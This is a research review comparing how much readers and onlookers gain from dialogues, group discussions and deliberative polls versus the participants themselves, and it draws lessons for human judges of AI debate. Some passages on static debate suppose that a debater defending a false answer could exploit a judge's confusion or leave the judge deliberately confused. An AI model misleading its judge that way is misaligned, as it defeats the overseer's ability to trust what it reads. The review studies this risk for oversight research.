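| Description of the figure | Monologue | Speaker's half of dialogue | Full dialogue |
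|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 53% | 64% |
| Second | 45% | 54% | 54% |
| Eighth | 32% | 46% | 47% |

The last row is surprising because outsiders still understood the dialogues better than the monologues. By the eighth description, speakers in the dialogues used fewer than seven words on average, compared with almost 18 in the monologues, and their listeners added about one word. Descriptions that short should be the kind of private abbreviation that outsiders can't follow.

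Catchpole's explanation is that the listener in a dialogue has already tested the description. In one of her recordings, the speaker thinks a figure looks like a duck, the listener has one that looks more like a chicken, and from then on they call it a chicken. A name that works for two people is more likely to work for a third than a name that only one person has considered. Hearing the listener's side may also help when a figure is new. The first row shows a rise from 53% to 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later study by Fox Tree and Mayer, cited by Rogers and colleagues, attributed the advantage of dialogue to hearing more than one perspective. That could explain part of the benefit in early descriptions, but it can hardly explain the benefit when the whole exchange is the word "chicken".

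Listeners can improve a speaker's performance without proposing anything. Catchpole describes an experiment by Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) in which people told a true story about a narrow escape. Listeners who were secretly counting how often the speaker used the letter t reacted less often with phrases such as "oh no!", and their speakers told the stories less well. The speakers didn't know about the counting, so the blank reactions may have unsettled them more than an ordinary lack of feedback would.

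Rogers and colleagues provide the comparison closest to reading a transcript. They gave some people the one-way written descriptions and others the typed conversations, always from the first time through the shapes. Those who read the conversations identified more shapes, even though the conversations were between other people and the one-way descriptions had mostly been written for strangers who would have only the text. Readers did better when the writer had received replies from someone else than when the writer had an unknown reader in mind. The conversations also contained more words, which may explain some of the benefit, although larger groups had wordier conversations than pairs and theirs were no easier to understand.

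### Other people's reactions

The same reactions that help a speaker can mislead an outsider. Tolins and Fox Tree (2015), in *Addressee Backchannels Can Bias Third-Party Memory and Judgment*, showed students a video of a woman describing her friend Katie. Each of Katie's eight traits could be read in two ways, such as thrifty or stingy, or persistent or stubborn. On a split screen, a listener either smiled and made approving comments or frowned and made disapproving ones. Both versions used the same footage of the speaker.

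After a filler task of 10 to 15 minutes, the students wrote down what they remembered about Katie. Two judges who didn't know which video each student had seen rated these accounts from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). The ratings averaged 1.16 for students who had seen the approving listener and 0.10 for those who had seen the disapproving one. Students who had seen the approving listener also rated Katie's personality more favourably and thought the speaker liked her more.

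Tolins and Fox Tree then changed what students believed about the listener. In a second experiment, they told students that the speaker couldn't see or hear the listener but that he knew Katie. The bias was about as large as before. In a third, they told students that he was a stranger to both women. Students could still tell whether he liked what he heard, but his reactions now made almost no difference to what they remembered (0.76 against 0.54) or how they judged Katie. Tolins and Fox Tree conclude that a listener's reactions bias third parties when the reactions suggest a view that speaker and listener share. The evidence that the view must seem shared is a little indirect, because they checked whether each experiment found a significant effect but didn't test whether the effects differed between experiments.

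They expect that an opponent's reactions would probably not have this effect, since opponents don't share a view. If that's right, a debater's scorn should be fairly unlikely to mislead a judge. The risk would come from points on which both debaters seem to agree, because a judge could easily take such a point as settled when one debater has merely decided it isn't worth disputing.

Bly (1993) found that overhearers could be better than addressees at noticing evasive answers. An addressee is trying to help the speaker make sense, so they may interpret a reply charitably when an overhearer would notice that it doesn't answer the question.

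### Watching someone else learn

Research on tutoring suggests that observers needn't fall further behind when learning physics from a conversation than when picking out a tangram, even though learning physics requires much more than working out what somebody means.

Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. Some students worked one-on-one with a human tutor. Others watched a video of another student's tutoring session, alone or with a partner. The rest studied without a video, alone or with a partner. The students who watched in pairs learned to solve the problems as well as the tutored students.

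This is close to the matched-reader design, because the observers worked from recordings of real sessions with a tutor who was responding to somebody else. By the measure used here, the observers' share of the tutored students' gain was near 100%. But each observer had a partner to talk to, so an observer who got confused could say so, and the partner might be able to explain. Chi and colleagues argue that talking to a partner turned the students into active observers, who worked things out for themselves instead of just taking in what the tutor said. They also found that the tutored students learned when they built up an idea themselves or together with the tutor, and learned much less from the tutor's own explanations.

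Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014) again found that observers working in pairs could learn as much as tutored students. Pairs who watched a video of a tutor working with a student also learned more than pairs who watched a tutor explaining the material alone, which agrees with the tangram results on dialogue and monologue. Failing to find a difference between observers and tutored students is weaker evidence than showing that they learned equally, especially when the groups are small. Still, an observer's disadvantage seems to depend a good deal on what they do while watching. Two judges who discussed a debate transcript before deciding might get more from it than one judge reading alone, even though neither could question the debaters.

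A tutor and student are on the same side, unlike debaters. Kuhn and colleagues (2024) came closer to debate by comparing people who watched two others argue with people who watched each of the two state a position alone. Watching the argument enriched the viewers' own reasoning more. This is encouraging for debate, since the usual alternative is to hear one adviser at a time. It doesn't show that the viewers learned as much as the people arguing, because the comparison was between two sets of viewers. Someone can also reason more richly about an issue without getting closer to the right answer.

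### When the outsider is the intended audience

In almost all of these experiments, the speaker was trying to help someone other than the outsider. In a debate between AI systems, both debaters are trying to convince the judge, even when the debate is static and the judge can only read it.

This should remove one part of the overhearer's disadvantage. A matcher and director can settle on "stair climber" because nobody else needs to understand it. Debaters would gain nothing from a private shorthand, because a judge who can't follow an argument is unlikely to reward it. Debaters also have a reason to explain what they both already know. If they have read a story that the judge hasn't, "his reaction to the letter proves it" would be useless until one of them says who received the letter and how he reacted.

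However, writing for the judge doesn't let the judge see what the debaters are discussing. When the text is hidden from the judge, the judge is rather like the people who heard six rounds of tangram descriptions without seeing a tangram. The judge is better off than those listeners because the debaters can quote the text, but the debaters choose what to quote.

A debater preparing a static debate may also know nothing about the judge who will read it, and then has to guess which terms need explaining. An explanation that suits most judges will still confuse a few and bore others. The friends in Fussell and Krauss's experiment had an advantage because the writers knew who would be reading.

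The other part of the disadvantage is unchanged, because the judge still has no way to signal confusion. Suppose a debater writes that a program fails because "the cached value is stale", meaning that the program has kept an old copy of a number that has since changed. A judge who takes "stale" to mean "unused" may misunderstand everything that follows. A participant would probably have asked, or said something odd enough to reveal the misunderstanding. Neither debater can tell that this judge is lost, so neither has a reason to go back and explain.

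The results on dialogue suggest that a stranger's questions can serve an outsider quite well, but an opposing debater may not ask the questions a newcomer needs. The matchers in those experiments didn't know the answer and wanted to find it, and they got stuck where a newcomer gets stuck. An opposing debater usually understands "stale" already, so the debate tests whether the argument can survive attack rather than whether a newcomer can follow it. The two tests overlap when a debater can win by pointing out that the other side has been vague. But if an argument is sound and hard to follow, the opponent would rather leave the judge confused than ask for a clearer explanation.

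The debaters' motives also make the judge's feedback less reliably helpful than a matcher's feedback in a tangram game. A director wants the matcher to find the right figure, so any sign of confusion leads to a better description. A debater wants to win, which usually means clearing up the judge's confusion when defending the true answer. A debater defending a false answer may instead learn from that confusion which misunderstanding to encourage. Letting the judge question the debaters, as some experiments do, gives both of them feedback they would otherwise lack.

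## When a small group discusses a question, how much of the change reaches people who only listen or read?

People who only hear or read a discussion can change their minds less than the people who take part, even if they follow all of it. Social psychologists found this in the 1960s, while trying to explain why people become willing to take bigger risks after discussing a risky decision in a small group. To test whether hearing the discussion was enough, they played recordings to other people, or gave them transcripts, and measured how much these listeners and readers changed.

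### Advising a chess player

The experiments mostly used written dilemmas about choosing between a safe option and a riskier one that would be better if it worked. In one, Mr. G., a low-ranked chess player, is playing against the tournament favourite. He notices a deceptive manoeuvre that could win the game quickly, but if it fails he will almost certainly lose. People mark the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to try it, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. A lower number means more willingness to take the risk.

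In 1961 Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found that groups who discussed a risky choice and agreed on an answer accepted lower odds of success, on average, than their members had accepted alone. Wallach, Kogan and Bem confirmed this the next year in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*. The answers members gave privately afterwards showed the same shift, so they weren't only going along with the group in public. The shift was still there two to six weeks later.

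Kogan and Wallach (1966), in *The Risky-Shift Phenomenon in Small Decision-Making Groups*, assigned some female undergraduates to groups that discussed the dilemmas and others to groups that heard tapes of those discussions. Each listening group therefore got nearly the same information as a discussing group. Both kinds of group became more willing to take risks, but the discussing groups moved significantly further. Kogan and Wallach concluded that information alone couldn't fully explain the shift.

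An experiment with transcripts instead of tapes gives an idea of the size of the difference. In *Information and Interaction in Group Risk Taking*, St. Jean (1970) assigned 120 students to eight conditions of 15. Everyone answered six dilemmas before and after the session. Each person's score was the sum of the six answers, from 6 to 60, with lower scores for more risk. Some students discussed the dilemmas in groups of five, while others read the verbatim transcript of an earlier discussion alone. In other sessions, students could share their arguments but not the odds they had chosen, or only the odds. Students in the control conditions worked on an unrelated logic puzzle.

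| What people received | Average shift towards risk in a group | Average shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full discussion, or its transcript | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Arguments only | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Other people's chosen odds only | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Unrelated puzzle | 0.9 | 0.3 |

People who read a full discussion moved about 39% as far as people who took part in one. The figure was also 39% when the discussions contained only arguments. For full discussions, it stays the same after subtracting the small shifts in the control conditions.

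The result is less precise than the matching figures make it look. With 15 people in each condition, the readers' shifts were only marginally significant. St. Jean's analysis also treated the 15 discussants in each condition as separate people, though they sat in three groups. People in the same group influence each other in the same direction, so the discussants provide much less evidence than 15 separate people would.

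The instructions differed as well. The experimenter told the discussants that hearing such a range of opinions "should have some impact on everyone's personal opinions", which is close to asking them to change their minds. The readers heard nothing so direct, and this probably makes the reader's share too low. But the readers also had to write down any pros and cons that the group had missed, which probably makes their share too high, because they may have thought harder than someone who simply reads a transcript.

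### What the listeners were missing

Kogan and Wallach favoured an explanation based on responsibility. In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, an experiment with real money, Wallach, Kogan and Bem proposed that people in a group feel less to blame if a gamble fails, because they made the decision together. Kogan and Wallach's listeners shifted even though they had made no decision with anyone, which this account would not predict. Shared responsibility can therefore explain at most the extra shift among people who took part in the discussion.

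Shared responsibility may not explain even that. People in St. Jean's groups shifted even though each marked their own final answer, so they had no joint decision to share the blame for. St. Jean also describes an experiment by Pruitt and Teger in which people first got to know each other by discussing something unrelated to risk. They then chose bets, knowing that the experimenters would average the group's choices and play the result for money. If shared responsibility were enough to make people bolder, it should have done so here, but they moved slightly towards caution, by an amount that could easily have been chance.

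Another explanation, from the psychologist Roger Brown, is that people like to think of themselves as at least as bold as their peers. When they find out that the others are just as bold, some of them move further to keep up. Brown thought that the arguments made no difference, which implies that someone who only reads a list of other people's answers should shift as much as a participant. St. Jean's results count against this, because the people who sat alone with such a list didn't move at all. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, Wallach and Kogan (1964) had people see one another's answers and reach agreement without discussion. The groups settled near the average of their starting positions. But when Teger and Pruitt later dropped the requirement to agree, they found a small shift towards risk.

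The remaining explanation is that group members pool their arguments. Each person starts with a few reasons and hears new ones, most of which favour the side the group already leans towards. Nordhøy, who analysed recordings of Stoner's groups, found that people made more statements in favour of risk on 10 of the 12 dilemmas, the same 10 on which opinion shifted towards risk. If arguments alone cause the shift, a listener who hears them should move as far as someone who takes part.

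Listeners and readers changed their views less than participants did, so the pooling of arguments doesn't fully explain the change. St. Jean suggested that arguments carry more weight with people when they come up in their own group, because the group's approval makes the arguments more noticeable. This explanation fits his results, but he thought of it after seeing them.

Myers, Wong and Murdoch, in *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift* (1971), tried again to separate arguments from positions. They used three dilemmas that usually move people towards risk and three that usually move them towards caution. Ten groups told one another their answers without discussing them, ten discussed the arguments without giving their answers, and ten did both. The average shifts in the expected direction, added across the two kinds of dilemma, were 0.33 points for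 positions only, 0.96 for arguments only and 0.53 for both. Each shift was statistically significant, but the differences between them weren't. The experiment therefore shows that people can shift without hearing one another's exact answers, but not that arguments move them more than positions do.

Even the groups that heard only arguments learned something about one another's positions. Their guesses of one another's exact answers were off by 2.11 points on average, compared with 0.84 in the groups that had heard the answers. But they came to believe that the average student leaned further in the favoured direction than they had first thought. Someone who spends three minutes listing reasons why Mr. G. should go ahead reveals roughly where they stand, and a reader can pick up the same hint from a transcript.

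In *Information weighting, familiarization, and the risky shift*, Knowles (1976) had people come up with arguments for taking a risk, either alone or in groups of five. Those who worked alone shifted as much as the groups. This seems to contradict St. Jean, whose solitary readers shifted much less than his groups. The difference may be that Knowles's solitary participants thought of the arguments themselves, while St. Jean's read someone else's. If so, readers miss out partly because they don't make the effort to produce arguments, which they could do without a group.

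### A group can become more extreme when only one person moves

By the early 1970s, psychologists thought that discussion pushed a group further in whichever direction it already leaned, whether or not the question involved risk. They call this effect group polarisation. Moscovici and Zavalloni had found that French students who were mildly favourable to de Gaulle became more so after discussing him, with their average rising from 0.90 to 1.18 on a scale from −3 to +3. When students discussed Americans, whom they viewed unfavourably, the average fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

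Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude pointed out in *Group-Induced Extremization* that such averages can move without anyone's opinion becoming more extreme. In their example, four people begin at +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of +1.5. After the discussion, the dissenter has moved to 0 and nobody else has changed, which raises the average to +2. The group has become more extreme on average only because one person gave up an opinion.

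They offered two reasons why a dissenter might change position. The majority will probably produce more arguments, some of them new to the dissenter, and the dissenter will also feel that the others expect agreement. A reader gets the arguments without the pressure to agree, so some of the gap between discussants and outsiders could come from a few dissenters giving in to that pressure. St. Jean's averages can't show whether this happened. The shift persisted in private answers weeks later, which suggests that pressure wasn't the only cause, though people can also come to believe what they first agreed to just to avoid conflict.

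### Hearing oneself argue

Participants also hear themselves speak. The effect of this is hard to isolate in an ordinary discussion, because people who talk a lot about an issue usually hear a lot about it from others too. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) avoided this problem by using a discussion that followed a timetable.

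They formed 35 groups of four students who already broadly agreed on five political issues, such as federal job programmes for young people in inner cities. The students met in pairs, 15 times each, for a minute at a time. One spoke for 30 seconds about an issue printed on a slip of paper, then the other spoke for 30 seconds, usually about a different issue. Nobody could interrupt or reply. Under the timetable, each student spoke about a given issue between zero and six times and heard about it between zero and five times, and the two numbers were almost unrelated.

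At the end, the students rated their attitudes on a scale that ran 14 points in each direction from neutral. With starting attitudes taken into account, a student's final attitude on an issue was 0.09 points more extreme for each time they had stated an opinion on it. It was 0.05 points more extreme for each time they had heard someone else's opinion on it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Each additional person they heard from added 0.21 points, a borderline result, so hearing three people give their views once each may change attitudes more than hearing one person give them three times.

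Stating an opinion six times would therefore add about half a point. That is a fairly large part of the polarisation in the experiment, since the students ended up about one point more extreme on issues they had discussed than on the others. The estimates for speaking and listening, 0.09 and 0.05, are too uncertain to show that speaking matters more.

Brauer and Judd had earlier found, with Downing, that people's attitudes become more extreme when they merely state them repeatedly. Their explanation is that people increasingly notice what fits their overall opinion and disregard the rest. Someone who has explained six times why the programmes are a good idea may have stopped thinking about the cost. The speaker learns nothing from this change, which readers don't undergo.

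Other people's reactions seem to strengthen the effect of repeated speaking on attitudes. Brauer and colleagues transcribed 16 of the groups, chosen because speaking had affected their members' attitudes especially strongly or especially weakly. The effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. In a second experiment, they told some groups to reuse one another's arguments and others to avoid doing so. Repeated speaking again had more effect where people reused each other's arguments.

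### Problems with a right answer

There is no correct set of odds for Mr. G., so nobody can say whether the groups that became bolder had learned something or made a mistake. Reasoning puzzles allow a stricter test. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

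Groups can do far better than individuals on some reasoning problems. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), describe an experiment by Moshman and Geil with the Wason selection task, which asks people which cards they must turn over to check whether a rule holds. Between 10% and 20% solved it alone, and between 70% and 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Psychologists call the usual pattern "truth wins", because one member who has understood the problem can typically convince the rest.

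However, the member who persuades the others might do so by sounding sure. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident member's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 pairs adopted it when it was wrong.

Trouche and colleagues tested how well arguments persuade without a confident person presenting them. They asked 42 students in Paris to solve the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After answering each problem, the students read a short printed argument from someone who had worked on it earlier. They couldn't hear the person's tone of voice or ask questions, and the argument had no phrases such as "it's obvious". When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched to it in 45% of cases. None of those who were already right switched after reading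 an argument for a wrong answer.

In further experiments, adults and ten-year-olds discussed such problems in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even when that member wasn't the most confident. Many of those persuaded could then solve a new problem of the same type alone, so they had understood the reasoning and not just copied the answer.

Taken at face value, reading a few printed lines had a little under half the effect of a discussion. The comparison is rough because the reader got a single argument, whereas a group member could hear the point explained three different ways. A full transcript would include those other explanations, along with replies to the objections of whoever was hardest to convince. It might therefore close much of the gap, at least for readers who get stuck in the same place as someone in the group. Researchers could test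 this fairly easily by giving new readers the transcripts of groups that solved the problem.

Nobody abandoned a right answer, which is encouraging, but the wrong arguments came from people who had made an honest mistake. A skilled debater with an incentive to mislead would presumably write more persuasive ones.

### Why a proof survives being written down

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether a right answer can spread beyond the people who first worked it out. They gave the bat-and-ball problem and a logic puzzle to 226 students at the University of Lyon, in 12 groups of about 19. Students in half the groups could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while the rest could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence. Discussion spread the right answer through the group, but looking at answers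 spread it little or not at all.

Claidière and colleagues then had people pass arguments along a chain. The right answer spread without loss, which is unusual for a message retold many times. When the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on arguments in the 1930s, nearly all of the content disappeared after a few retellings. In Claidière's chains, knowing that most people held the belief didn't help, and knowing that an authority held it made little difference.

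A reader can check the bat-and-ball argument because the prices are in the question and the sums take a few seconds. If the previous person in the chain garbled the explanation, a reader who understands the problem can correct it before passing it on, which is probably why so little gets lost. Readers can't correct a garbled version of "I'd go for it at 3 in 10" this way. How seriously to take that judgment depends on who made it, whether they know anything about chess, and how sure they seemed, and much of this is missing from a transcript.

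It therefore matters whether someone who couldn't have found an answer can recognise it when they see it. Researchers call this demonstrability. *The more the merrier?* (2018) explains that when demonstrability is low, members who failed to solve a problem may also fail to recognise another member's correct solution, so the group can get the answer wrong even when one member knows it. A reader of the discussion is no better placed to recognise the correct answer.

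Discussion doesn't always help much, even when logic can settle the question. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) tested individuals and groups on syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion either follows from two statements or doesn't. The syllogisms had factual content, so people's beliefs about the conclusion could distract them. Groups did better than individuals, but the improvement was modest compared with the one on the Wason task, which logic also settles.

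Most questions that people would want a debate to settle are easier to check than Mr. G.'s chess game but harder to check than the price of a ball. Procedures that narrow a dispute to a single step are meant to make the question easier to check, so that the judge only has to verify something simple.

### What a judge can do without

The reader's share is measured against the participants' whole shift, including changes that would not help a judge. A member may accept longer odds because the others will share the blame, or because three people are waiting for a fourth to agree, without learning anything more about Mr. G.'s chances. Members may also become firmer in an opinion just by repeating it. So the 61% of the shift that St. Jean's readers missed isn't a measure of how much learning they missed.

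It is less clear whether a judge loses anything by not being influenced by other people's positions. When several people have studied a question separately and agree, their agreement is evidence the judge should consider. But a debater's assigned position is not evidence, so only the arguments are useful to the judge.

Speaking can also lead to real learning when it makes people work something out, as it did for the tutored students who built up ideas themselves. The students in the timetabled discussions mostly repeated opinions they already held. A judge who never has to put an argument into words misses the learning that comes from working it out, but also avoids rehearsing existing opinions.

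Only reading the debate may even be an advantage. Mercier, who worked on the bat-and-ball experiments, argued in a 2016 review that reasoning leads to better results the more people evaluate others' arguments instead of producing their own. A judge who reads a debate only has to evaluate arguments, while a participant also has to produce them and may have an earlier answer to defend.

Readers of a transcript also can't hear which speaker sounded surer. The pairs that Zarnoth and Sniezek studied often adopted a wrong answer that one member was confident in. Someone who only read their reasoning would have had one less reason to accept that answer, unless the wording also showed confidence.

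## Do citizens who read or watch a deliberation change as much as those who take part?

People usually have opinions on political questions before they discuss them, and have often taken a side, whereas few have an opinion about Mr. G.'s chess game before a psychologist asks for one. Researchers have also run some of the largest experiments on discussion in politics, because governments and universities now regularly bring citizens together to study a public issue.

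The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a few days discussing the issue. Those who accept get briefing papers that people with opposing views have checked for balance. They talk in groups of about a dozen, with a moderator who keeps the discussion going but gives no opinion. Each group also chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree. At the end, everyone answers the same survey again in confidence, and nobody has to reach agreement. A citizens' jury is smaller, with up to about two dozen people, and tries to agree on a recommendation.

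If the briefing papers cause most of the change in opinion, someone who reads them at home loses little by missing the meeting. If the discussion causes it, an outsider might still get some of the benefit from a recording or a transcript.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with 844 people who answered the same surveys but got no briefing papers and joined no organised discussions. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans started out deeply divided, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

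Some of the changes among participants were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
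| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The usual change was smaller. The average gap between the parties across the 26 divisive proposals shrank from about 3.9 points to 3.0. The control group hardly changed.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings moved by less than one point.

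The two groups may have differed from the start. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the organisers assigned people to the groups at random. But 2,741 people in the invited group answered the first survey, and only 526 became delegates. People willing to give up a weekend to discuss policy with strangers may also be more willing than the control group to change their minds.

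The bigger problem in judging what an outsider misses is that the control group had neither the papers nor the discussion, so the comparison measures the effect of the entire weekend.

### Reading the papers or going to the meeting

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia to see when the jurors changed their minds. Their attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads, as a reader can also do. However, the information came first, and jurors who had already changed position had less reason to change again during the discussion.

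In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by varying the order in which people discussed two issues. In their deliberative poll, 132 people from the New Haven area in Connecticut considered whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received papers on both issues. Half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. Everyone answered the survey again between the two discussions, when each person had discussed one issue at the meeting but had only read about the other, or perhaps talked about it at home.

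The table gives the changes up to that point, which Farrar and colleagues measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive numbers are moves in the direction the whole sample eventually took. The last two columns show the rise in correct answers to factual questions.

| Issue | Opinion, after discussing it | Opinion, before discussing it | Facts, after discussing it | Facts, before discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
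| Tax sharing | 0.31 | −0.01 | 40 points | 6 points |
| Airport | 0.17 | 0.09 | 16 points | 9 points |

On tax sharing, the views of people who had only received the papers didn't change. When they later discussed the issue, their views moved by 0.32, about as much as those of the people who had already discussed it. On the airport, people who hadn't discussed the issue changed their views half as much as those who had, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

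Farrar and colleagues think the results differed between the two issues because people already knew more about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Fishkin and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that people who only receive information change little or not at all. That claim fits the tax results much better than the airport results.

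Even the tax result may reflect people not reading the papers more than the effect of reading them. Before discussing tax sharing, people got only 34% of the factual questions about it right, up from 27% when the organisers first contacted them. Many may have skipped a dull document about municipal finance. A judge in an AI debate whose job is to read the transcript would presumably pay more attention.

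The sessions also gave people new information through a panel of experts, and Farrar and colleagues couldn't separate the panel's effect from that of the small-group discussion. Someone who watched the panel on video might have learned much of what the participants learned.

### A video in Tanzania

An experiment in Tanzania gave some people the information without the discussion. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of about 2,000 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods on what the country should do with its recently discovered reserves of natural gas, which were large. In half of these places, survey teams invited seven of the ten respondents to watch a 30-minute film on the arguments for and against various policies, and all 702 people invited watched it. The researchers then randomly chose 401 of the viewers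 to attend a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came.

Sandefur and colleagues interviewed people again by phone over the following weeks. They reported changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 62% of it.

| Outcome | Film only | Film and deliberation |
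|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | more than +0.3 |
| Support for selling the gas abroad | no clear change | nearly +0.3 |
| Support for giving out the revenue as cash | no clear change | about −0.3 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | no clear change | about +0.3 |
| Support for public oversight of the revenue | no clear change | +0.14 |
| Support for saving the revenue | no clear change | no clear change |

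People who watched the film learned something about the gas, but their opinions didn't detectably change. The Center for Global Development, a research institute that worked on the study, reports that 62% of the control group preferred selling the gas for revenue over using it for cheaper electricity, compared with 65% of those who had only watched the film.

On these figures, the film's viewers gained less than half as much knowledge as the people who also deliberated, and showed almost none of their change in opinion. The knowledge figure is rather uncertain, because Sandefur and colleagues also describe the two groups' gains as statistically indistinguishable. The film also shouldn't be treated as a record of the deliberation, because its viewers had half an hour of film while the deliberators had two days with experts and fellow citizens.

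Pressure to conform doesn't seem to explain why the deliberators changed more, though it could explain some of the shift in the laboratory groups that discussed Mr. G. The organisers had formed the groups at random, so some started with a majority on one side and some with a majority on the other. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards their own group's initial majority, or towards the views of its men or its moderator. People also answered the final survey individually, by phone, after they had gone home.

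None of the experiments in New Haven, Tanzania or Dallas used a matched-reader design. However, organisers often record the small groups and could give the recordings to people who had the same briefing but stayed at home.

### Hearing an argument meant for someone else

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) came closer to comparing participants with listeners by examining what members of each group said to each other. It used transcripts from a 2004 online deliberative poll, in which people discussed national issues such as the Iraq war and free trade for five hours over voice chat. The transcripts covered 15 groups with 264 members in total. Coders recorded whether each statement was addressed to the entire group or to one person, and how well the speaker had supported it with reasons.

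Suppose Dan says that tariffs protect jobs, and Maria replies that they also raise costs for the factory where he works. A dozen other people hear her reply. Westwood asked whether people like Dan, who had such arguments addressed to them, changed more than others in their group.

Each reasoned argument that someone received from a more liberal member was associated with a move of 0.2 to 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point opinion scale. Arguments from more conservative members were associated with smaller moves in the conservative direction, of up to 0.1 points, on three of the four issues Westwood analysed in detail.

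This may be partly because people argue better when they address someone. About 75% of statements to an individual gave a reasonably developed justification, compared with 41% of statements to the group. But everyone in the group heard those better arguments, so their quality alone doesn't explain why Dan moved further than the rest. Maria's reply probably worked better on Dan because it responded to what he had just said, and because people pay more attention to remarks addressed to them.

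People may also move toward the views in the replies they receive without being persuaded by them. Someone who starts on the conservative side of a group will get most of their replies from people more liberal than they are. They also have more room to move in a liberal direction, and people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give milder ones in the next even if nothing happens in between. Westwood's analysis controls for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but it controls for which side they were on only indirectly, through party membership. People also weren't chosen at random to receive arguments, and a member who sounds undecided may attract more of them.

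The judge of an AI debate is less like the silent members of Dan's group, because both debaters are addressing the judge.

Westwood found no general link between how much people learned and how much they changed their opinions, but in New Haven the groups that learned most about tax sharing also changed their opinions most. Westwood suggests that learning affects opinions more on obscure subjects, where people form a view as they go, than on national issues, where they already have one. In Tanzania, the film's viewers learned without changing their opinions. A quiz on the contents of a transcript would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the transcript had persuaded anyone.

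### What reaches everyone else

A few hundred people can't change public opinion by themselves, so organisers also want the results to reach people who didn't take part. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* mentions that media coverage can do this, as can campaigners who repeat the reasons participants gave for their conclusions.

Word of mouth doesn't seem to spread the effects of a deliberation. In the Tanzanian communities where some people had watched the film or travelled to Dar es Salaam, Sandefur and colleagues also interviewed neighbours who had done neither. They found no detectable effect on these neighbours' knowledge or opinions. The participants may have said little about the event, or they may have passed on their conclusions without the arguments behind them.

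Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review reaches voters more directly. A panel of about two dozen citizens spends several days studying a ballot proposal, then writes a one-page statement that the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter. In an online experiment on one of these statements, Gastil and colleagues (2018) found that reading it affected both what voters knew about the proposal and how they intended to vote, so people can change without attending a deliberation. But a systematic review by van der Does and Jacquet found that the evidence for most effects on non-participants was still tentative because there were so few studies.

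Studies like the one in Oregon test summaries, which can work differently from transcripts. A summary leaves out the failed arguments and the replies that defeated them, so readers can't check how well a claim stood up to criticism. But it is also much shorter and clearer, so more people will finish it.

A summary also tells voters what a group of ordinary citizens concluded after days of study. Some voters may simply trust the panel, as Ruth could have copied the last probability Ann and Ben announced. That can be sensible, but the judge of an AI debate has no neutral panel to trust.

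### Watching candidates debate

Election debates are more like AI debates in this respect. The candidates try to persuade the audience rather than each other, and most of the audience can only watch.

Warner, McKinney and colleagues studied the reactions of 5,780 viewers to 30 performances in American presidential and vice-presidential debates between 2004 and 2016. Viewers tended to like their own party's candidate more after watching, but their opinions of the other party's candidate did not change consistently. In Dallas, by contrast, people who spent a weekend with members of the other party became much warmer towards that party, while their feelings about their own hardly changed. The comparison is loose, because one study measured feelings about candidates and the other measured feelings about parties, and a debate lasts a couple of hours at most.

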